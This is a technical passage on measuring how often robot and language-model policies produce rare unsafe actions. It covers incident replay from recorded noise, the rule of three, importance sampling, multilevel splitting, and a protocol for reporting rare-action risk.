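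To make the distinction, investigators need to reproduce the decision and then see what other draws would have done:

1. Load the exact model version and sampler settings, with the observation as the network received it.
2. Run the policy with the recorded initial noise and any noise added during sampling, or with the random seed that generated them, and check that it produces the recorded action.
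3. Compare this action with the commands sent to the motors. A difference points to smoothing, a safety filter or other software after the policy.
4. Draw thousands of new actions from the same observation and count how many would have caused the accident.

If one in 1,000 sampled actions leads to a collision, bad luck in sampling is a plausible explanation for the collision. If 900 do, the policy was unsafe in that situation, and a different sample would probably not have helped. At rates in between, sampling determined whether the collision happened on that occasion, but the policy was still too dangerous to run in that situation.

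The model version matters because retraining can change which noise leads to which route. The noise also needs to be recorded precisely, because with a slope of 3,200 cm per unit of noise, rounding to two decimal places can move the gripper by up to 16 cm. The noise takes little storage. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each needs 350 noise values, or about 1.4 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. At one chunk per second, that is about 5 megabytes an hour, and storing a random seed instead takes even less.

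If the robot ranks several candidate actions, the log should include all of them with their scores. Without the rejected candidates, investigators cannot tell whether the checker overlooked an acceptable action or had none to choose from. Many of *DreamAvoid*'s failures were of the second kind. The log should also record contact forces and the time of any operator intervention, so that investigators do not mistake a run stopped just before a collision for an ordinary task failure.

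Replaying a single decision works best when one action chunk caused the harm. If a small error grew over several chunks, a different early sample would have changed every later observation, but the log contains only the observations from the actual run. Investigators would have to simulate the rest of each alternative run, and the simulator would introduce its own errors in contact and motion.

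## Estimating the probability of a rare unsafe action

After an accident, investigators can sample the policy again on the recorded observation to see how likely the accident was. Engineers can use the same method before an accident to estimate the probability of unsafe actions that almost never appear in ordinary trials, but they first have to decide which probability they want.

### Risk per draw, per episode and in use

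The risk per draw belongs to a single situation. If *U*(*o*) is the set of actions that are unsafe for observation *o*, the risk is

*p*(*o*) = P(π(*z*, *o*) ∈ *U*(*o*))

where *z* is ordinary Gaussian noise. The risk per episode is the probability that a whole run contains at least one unsafe action. It depends on how many chunks the policy draws while harm is possible, and on where the earlier chunks take the robot. The risk in use is the average risk per episode over the situations that the robot meets at work.

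Suppose one run in 50 includes the obstacle from the gripper example, and in those runs the policy draws three independent chunks while a collision is possible. If the risk per draw at the obstacle is 1%, the accumulation formula gives a risk per episode of 3% in those runs, and the risk in use is 0.06% per run. At 1,000 runs a day, the robot hits the obstacle about four times a week. If the robot moves to a workplace where every run includes the obstacle, the risk in use rises to 3% with the same policy.

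*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over real environments and estimates it by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. This suits success rates, but if a harm is so rare that it never occurs in the real trials, those trials can't show whether the simulator gets its frequency right.

A policy's risk in the worst situation it encounters matters as well as its average risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how the highest risk from any single query grows as a language model answers more queries. Likewise, the more scenes a robot encounters, the riskier the worst of them tends to be. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, and the equivalent assumption about scenes is a strong one for a robot in a new building.

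### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without an unsafe event. If the true risk per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use the same formula, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives it for small trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest.

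With 300 clean trials, the limit is 0.99%. This doesn't mean that the risk is below 1% with 95% probability. It means that a policy with a 1% risk would produce such a clean record only about 5% of the time. Lower limits quickly become expensive:

| Upper limit to establish | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 days |
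| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

One unsafe event in 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of such an event from 0.99% to about 1.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to decide whether a policy is reliable enough to deploy. It keeps the confidence level separate from the acceptable risk. For example, an engineer who accepts a 5% failure risk needs 45 trials without a failure for 90% confidence and 59 for 95%.

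Repeating the test until a policy passes makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose engineers retrain after every failed test, but each new version still has a 1% chance of an unsafe action per trial. About one such version in 20 would pass a 300-trial test by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. By the same standard, distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 0.05% risk takes about 47,000 trials per policy.

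All these figures assume independent trials, but robot trials often share an operator, a table layout or a camera position. In the benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper therefore recommends treating the run as the statistical unit, or accounting for the dependence between jobs. If ten runs contain 300 jobs without an unsafe action, but the danger depends entirely on how a run starts, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

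### Drawing chunks without moving the robot

Moving the robot and resetting the scene take up most of the time in a trial. Engineers can estimate the risk per draw without doing either, by loading a recorded observation, drawing action chunks from the policy, and using a checker to calculate whether each planned motion would break a safety constraint.

Jia and colleagues found that a flow policy took 28 milliseconds to generate each chunk. At that speed, drawing 3 million chunks one at a time would take about 23 hours, but a GPU can generate many at once. In VLAs such as ScaleVLA, the large vision-language part also needs to process the observation only once, however many chunks the policy draws from it.

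Drawing many action chunks per situation does not make up for testing the policy in too few situations. Suppose engineers record 1,000 independent situations, draw 3,000 chunks from each, and find nothing unsafe. The average risk per draw over those situations is then below about one in a million, with 95% confidence, but one of them could still have a risk of 0.1% per draw. The policy could also fail every time in some kind of situation that makes up 0.3% of those it encounters in use. A sample of 1,000 situations would miss that kind entirely about 5% of the time, so ruling out rarer kinds with the same confidence requires recording more situations.

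The checker's errors also matter more when the risk is small. If one chunk in a million is unsafe and the checker wrongly flags one safe chunk in 10,000, then 3 million draws produce about 300 false alarms and three correct ones. The raw count overstates the risk about a hundredfold, so engineers have to recheck the flagged chunks with a slower, more accurate simulator. Rechecking them doesn't find the unsafe chunks that the checker passed. For instance, a purely geometric checker will accept a chunk that presses too hard on something the robot is supposed to touch.

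Resampling a single action chunk also misses dangers that build up over several chunks, so engineers have to simulate whole episodes to estimate the risk per episode.

### Importance sampling over the initial noise

Even cheap draws run out if the risk is low enough. With *N* ordinary draws, the relative standard error of the estimated risk is

√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*))

so an error of 10% takes about 100/*p* draws, or 100 million for a risk of one in a million. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing more noise from the dangerous region and giving each of those draws less weight.

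Let φ(*z*) be the density of the ordinary noise, and let 1<sub>U</sub>(*z*) be 1 if *z* leads to an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by another density *q* leaves the risk unchanged:

*p* = ∫ 1<sub>U</sub>(*z*) φ(*z*) d*z* = ∫ 1<sub>U</sub>(*z*) [φ(*z*)/*q*(*z*)] *q*(*z*) d*z*

Engineers can therefore draw *z*₁, …, *z*<sub>N</sub> from *q*, which statisticians call the proposal, and calculate

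*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ 1<sub>U</sub>(*z*<sub>i</sub>) *w*(*z*<sub>i</sub>), with *w*(*z*) = φ(*z*)/*q*(*z*)

The expected value of this estimate is *p*, provided that *q* is positive wherever an unsafe *z* is possible. The method suits flow policies well because the initial noise fully determines the action. The weight is a ratio of two known densities of *z*, so the method doesn't require calculating the probability of the action itself.

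Suppose an action is unsafe exactly when one coordinate of the noise exceeds 4. This happens in one draw out of about 31,600, so ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a 10% relative error. Now draw that coordinate from a Gaussian centred on 4 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 1. Half the draws are unsafe, and each has the weight

*w*(*z*) = exp(8 − 4*z*)

A draw at 4.5, for example, counts as 0.000045 of an unsafe event. The average squared contribution of a draw is

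∫<sub>4</sub><sup>∞</sup> φ(*z*)² / φ(*z* − 4) d*z* = *e*¹⁶ × (1 − Φ(8)) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

which is 5.51 times *p*². Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.51 per draw. For a 10% error, *N* = 4.51 / 0.1² ≈ 450, about 7,000 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling needs.

This calculation assumes that the engineer knows which coordinate matters. In a chunk with 350 noise values, drawing every value with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 multiplies the average squared weight by about 210, even if only one of the values affects safety, and this makes the estimate less precise. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) builds its proposal around the point that dominates the rare event, called the instanton. For Gaussian noise, the natural choice is the shortest noise vector that leads to an unsafe action, and engineers can search for it with gradients if the policy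 and the safety cost are differentiable.

The thin strip of noise that leads to bridge actions may lie close to zero, in which case moving the centre of the proposal outwards would make the estimate worse. Repeated halving works better here. Suppose one noise value leads left, another two units away leads right, and a strip with a probability of one in a million lies between them near zero. The strip is about 2.5 millionths of a unit wide. Engineers can find it in at most 20 steps by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends lead to different routes. They can then concentrate the proposal there.

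### An estimate that is falsely low

If the action is also unsafe when the same coordinate is below −3, the true risk is 0.138%. Draws centred on 4 land below −3 about once in 800 billion, so 450 draws will almost certainly give an estimate near 0.0032%, which is 44 times too low. The calculated error will still be about 10%, because it is based only on the weights of the sampled actions.

The estimate is still unbiased because the rare draw that lands below −3 has a weight of at least 485 million, which makes up for all the estimates that were too low. But an engineer who runs the calculation once will almost certainly get one of the low estimates.

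A partial remedy is to take half the draws from the ordinary noise distribution, which keeps every weight below 2. With 3,000 ordinary draws, at least one will land below −3 about 98% of the time, but a missed region with a probability of one in 100,000 would show up only 3% of the time. Importance sampling can precisely estimate the probability of a known danger, but the rule of three still limits what ordinary draws can rule out elsewhere.

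### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the dangerous region in stages, so the engineer doesn't need to know in advance where it is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the method as a product of conditional probabilities:

*p* = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(unsafe | last level)

Each level is a stricter threshold on a danger score, such as the clearance between the gripper and an obstacle. For a flow policy, the procedure could look like this:

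1. Draw 1,000 noise vectors and score the resulting actions.
2. Set the threshold so that the most dangerous 10% pass, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the set to 1,000 with altered copies of the survivors. The formula *z*′ = √(1 − β²) *z* + βξ, with fresh Gaussian noise ξ and β between 0 and 1, preserves the ordinary noise distribution. If an altered copy no longer passes the threshold, keep the unaltered one.
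4. Repeat with stricter thresholds until the threshold is the actual safety limit.
5. Multiply the shares that passed.

If the danger score is the noise coordinate and the limit is 4, the thresholds are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4. One-tenth of the draws at each of the first four levels pass that level's threshold, and 31.7% of the draws at the last level exceed 4, so the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 0.0000317. Estimating it with a 10% relative error takes about 19,000 draws if the draws at each level are independent. Altered copies resemble their originals, so the real number is higher, but it should still be far below the 3.2 million draws that direct sampling needs.

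*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to whole simulated drives. It discards the safer drives, copies the more dangerous ones, and resimulates the copies from an intermediate moment. The same approach could estimate a robot's risk per episode. Splitting also produces examples of the failure, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) counts as an advantage when testing neural networks.

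Splitting works poorly when there are no intermediate outcomes between safe and unsafe. The gripper's perfect imitator passes the obstacle at −10 or +10 cm, always with 6 cm to spare, or hits it at +3 cm. Every safe draw has the same score, so there are no intermediate thresholds between the safe draws and the collision. The sample can also fill up with copies from one dangerous region and lose another, which again makes the estimate too low.

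### A quadruped on difficult terrain

The closest robot study varies the situations instead of the action noise. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) trains a small network to score how likely a policy is to fail in a given situation. The paper calls this network a criticality world model, although it predicts only risk and not what the robot will see next.

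In the simulated test with the lowest failure rate, a four-legged Go2 robot walks over bumps and hollows. There are 10,000 possible terrain settings, which differ in the distance, sideways position, radius and height of the bump. The training loop works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and label the last few moments before each failure as dangerous.
2. Train the criticality model on these labels.
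3. Use its scores to choose difficult terrain more often, while still giving every setting some chance.
4. Train a specialist policy on the new runs, resampled to roughly restore the ordinary terrain frequencies.
5. At deployment, let the specialist act when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the original policy otherwise.

He and colleagues use the same scores to measure the failure rate. If *P* is the ordinary probability of a terrain setting and *q* its probability in the test, a run has the weight *W* = Π *P*/*q*, multiplied over all the terrain choices in the run. The estimated failure rate is

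(1/*N*) Σ *W*<sub>i</sub> × (1 if run *i* failed, 0 otherwise)

The original policy failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, 120,000 ordinary runs would contain about 43 failures. In the guided test, the original policy failed at least 681 times, counting only the runs in which the improved system succeeded in the matching run. The improved system failed in another 335 runs where the original succeeded.

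| Go2 system | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 3.58 |
| Extra training on random terrain, best round | 3.57 |
| The same, with switching between policies | 3.38 |
| Guided training, round 3 | 2.48 |
| Guided training, round 6 | 2.43 |
| Round 6 with a lower switching threshold | 1.47 |

The total reduction is 59%, but almost half of it came from changing the threshold after training. The random and guided versions also used different training settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of choosing difficult terrain.

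In simulated manipulation with unexpected forces, using the specialist all the time reduced the failure rate from 5.84% to 2.08%. The reductions were smaller for VLAs, from 1.87% to 1.40% on LIBERO and from 14.4% to 13.3% on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. On both benchmarks, the specialist alone failed more often than the original policy. Training on rare difficulties can therefore worsen performance in ordinary situations, and good results then depend on switching correctly between the two policies.

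In 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate, the estimated probability of an unsafe action fell from 11.15% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.72% (1.3% to 6.6%). The effective sample size, (Σ*W*)² / Σ*W*², was only 12.44, so the weights were about as uneven as if 12 trials had counted fully and the rest not at all.

These failure rates include outcomes that may be harmless. On Go2, a run counted as a failure if the robot fell, hit something hard, got stuck or ran out of time. The estimates also cover variation in terrain, forces and object positions, so they do not show how much of the risk in any one situation comes from the policy's own random draws.

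### Language-model events as rare as one in a billion

Language-model researchers have studied the case where the situation stays fixed and only the model's random choices vary. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a specified rare output for a given prompt. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model until it produces that output often, samples from the copy, and uses importance weights to correct for the fine-tuning.

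A language model gives the exact probability of every token it samples. The weight of an output is therefore the product of its tokens' probability ratios, where each ratio is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

If *r* is the probability of the event under the copy, the variance of the estimate from *N* samples is

(*p*²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*]

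The first term is large when the copy rarely produces the event. The second is large when the relative frequencies of outcomes within the event differ greatly between the copy and the original model, and χ² measures this difference. In the Gaussian example, *r* is 50%, the first term is 1 and the second is 3.51, so their sum is again 4.51.

Training has to reduce both terms. One part of the objective rewards a smooth proxy for the event, such as a higher probability of the target word at every position. The other penalises the copy for departing from the original model, and software adjusts this penalty according to the effective sample size. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can be high even when the copy misses whole groups of outputs, as in the example of draws below −3.

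They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most tests, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in the output. They chose such events because the model's own next-token probabilities give a reliable reference value even when the event's probability is one in a billion.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Small. Sample counts are the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference, and the last column includes training the copy.

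| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token, 50-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
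| Three common tokens in order | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | none, 59 times dearer |

For single tokens in this range of probabilities, the saving stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level shown and for all three output lengths. The saving was much smaller for combinations of tokens, which are probably more like a robot accident that needs several things to go wrong. For common events, training the copy takes more compute than it saves.

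The estimates are accurate to within about an order of magnitude. With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability may therefore be about one in 70 million. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to check whether a policy just meets a limit.

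### What would have to change for robot policies

Token-by-token VLAs such as OpenVLA also give exact token probabilities, so Iterative Unalignment could work on them with few changes. Engineers would need a smooth proxy for harm, such as expected clearance from an obstacle. The proxy should score every kind of unsafe action highly, because otherwise the copy may learn to produce one kind and miss another.

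A flow policy does not directly give the probability density of the actions it samples. To reweight samples from a fine-tuned copy of the network, engineers need each action's density under both networks, which they can get only by following the flow backwards and adding up how much it stretches or compresses the space. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, did this with a guided weather model to estimate the frequency of tropical cyclones near Miami. Strong guidance made the weights vary so much that they had to reduce it to a tenth. At their strictest detection threshold, about 4,700 guided samples gave a relative error of 34%, compared with 41% for a similar number of unguided samples. Each guided sample took 33 times as long, so drawing more unguided samples would have reduced the error in less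 time.

For flow policies, it is simpler to keep the network fixed and train only a new distribution *q* for the initial noise *z*. The weight is then φ(*z*)/*q*(*z*), and the calculation accounts for the exact number of integration steps the robot uses.

Diffusion policies that add fresh Gaussian noise at every step allow another approach. Suppose an ordinary step has mean *m* and variance *v*, guidance moves the mean by *d*, and the sampler draws noise ε. The logarithm of the step's weight is

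−‖*d*‖²/(2*v*) − ⟨*d*, ε⟩/√*v*

and the logarithms add up over the steps. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use such weights in a method that resembles splitting. They guide a population of samples towards the event, and whenever the weights become too uneven, they copy samples with high weights and drop those with low ones.

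A test of the method on a climate model covered three combinations of extreme heat and dryness. The estimates were within 4% of reference values from about 10 million ordinary samples. The method reduced computation 9-fold for a probability of 0.3%, 47-fold for 0.02% and 1,413-fold for 0.0014%.

The climate model used 200 denoising steps, while many robot policies use about ten. With fewer steps, guidance has to move the sample further at each one, which would probably make the weights more uneven. The formula also requires *v* to be greater than zero, so guidance must stop before any final step that adds no noise.

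Whole episodes are harder still, because the chunks' weights multiply together. If a run has 60 chunks and the proposal shifts the noise of each by one standard deviation in one direction, the average squared weight is *e*⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. The proposal should therefore change the noise only at the few moments when harm is possible. Engineers could combine this with the criticality model, using the model to sample the situation *s* and a second proposal to sample the noise *z*. The weight would be [*P*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × [φ(*z*)/*q*(*z* | *s*)]. None of these studies tests that combination on a robot.

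### A protocol for reporting rare-action risk

1. **Define the unsafe event** in physical terms, such as contact above a stated force, and count it separately from task failure. Report how often the checker misses unsafe actions and how often it flags safe ones.
2. **State which risk the number describes**: per draw, per episode or in use. For the risk in use, describe where the situations come from and how often each kind occurs at work.
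3. **Fix the system before the test**, including the model version, the number of sampling steps, the chunk length and any ranking or safety filter. Report results with and without the filter, and repeat the test after retraining.
4. **Set the number of trials in advance**, or use a sequential test that allows for early stopping. Report every version tested, including those that failed.
5. **Report counts as well as rates**: independent situations, runs, draws and unsafe events. Calculate the upper limit from the units that are actually independent.
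6. **Show the riskiest situations**, not only the average. Draw again from each of them, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high.
7. **For a weighted estimate**, publish the proposal, the effective sample size, the largest weight and the spread over repeated estimates. Test the method first on a more common event that ordinary sampling can also measure, such as passing within 5 cm of the obstacle instead of touching it. State how many ordinary draws searched for dangers that the proposal may have missed.
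8. **Replay flagged actions** in a detailed simulator or with harmless stand-ins on the real robot, along with a random sample of accepted ones.
9. **Convert the result into expected events** for the planned hours of use and number of robots, and give the upper limit in the same units.

An invented result for a gripper policy shows why the separate entries matter:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Situations and draws | 1,000 independent situations, 3,000 ordinary draws from each |
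| Unsafe actions found | 12, in two situations |
| Average risk per draw | 4 in a million |
| Risk per draw in the worst situation | 0.21%, from 100,000 new draws |
| Share of situations where 3,000 draws reveal an unsafe action | 0.2%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.63% |

In the worst situation, a robot that draws one chunk a second would have a 50% chance of an unsafe action within about five and a half minutes, even though this policy would look very safe from the average alone.
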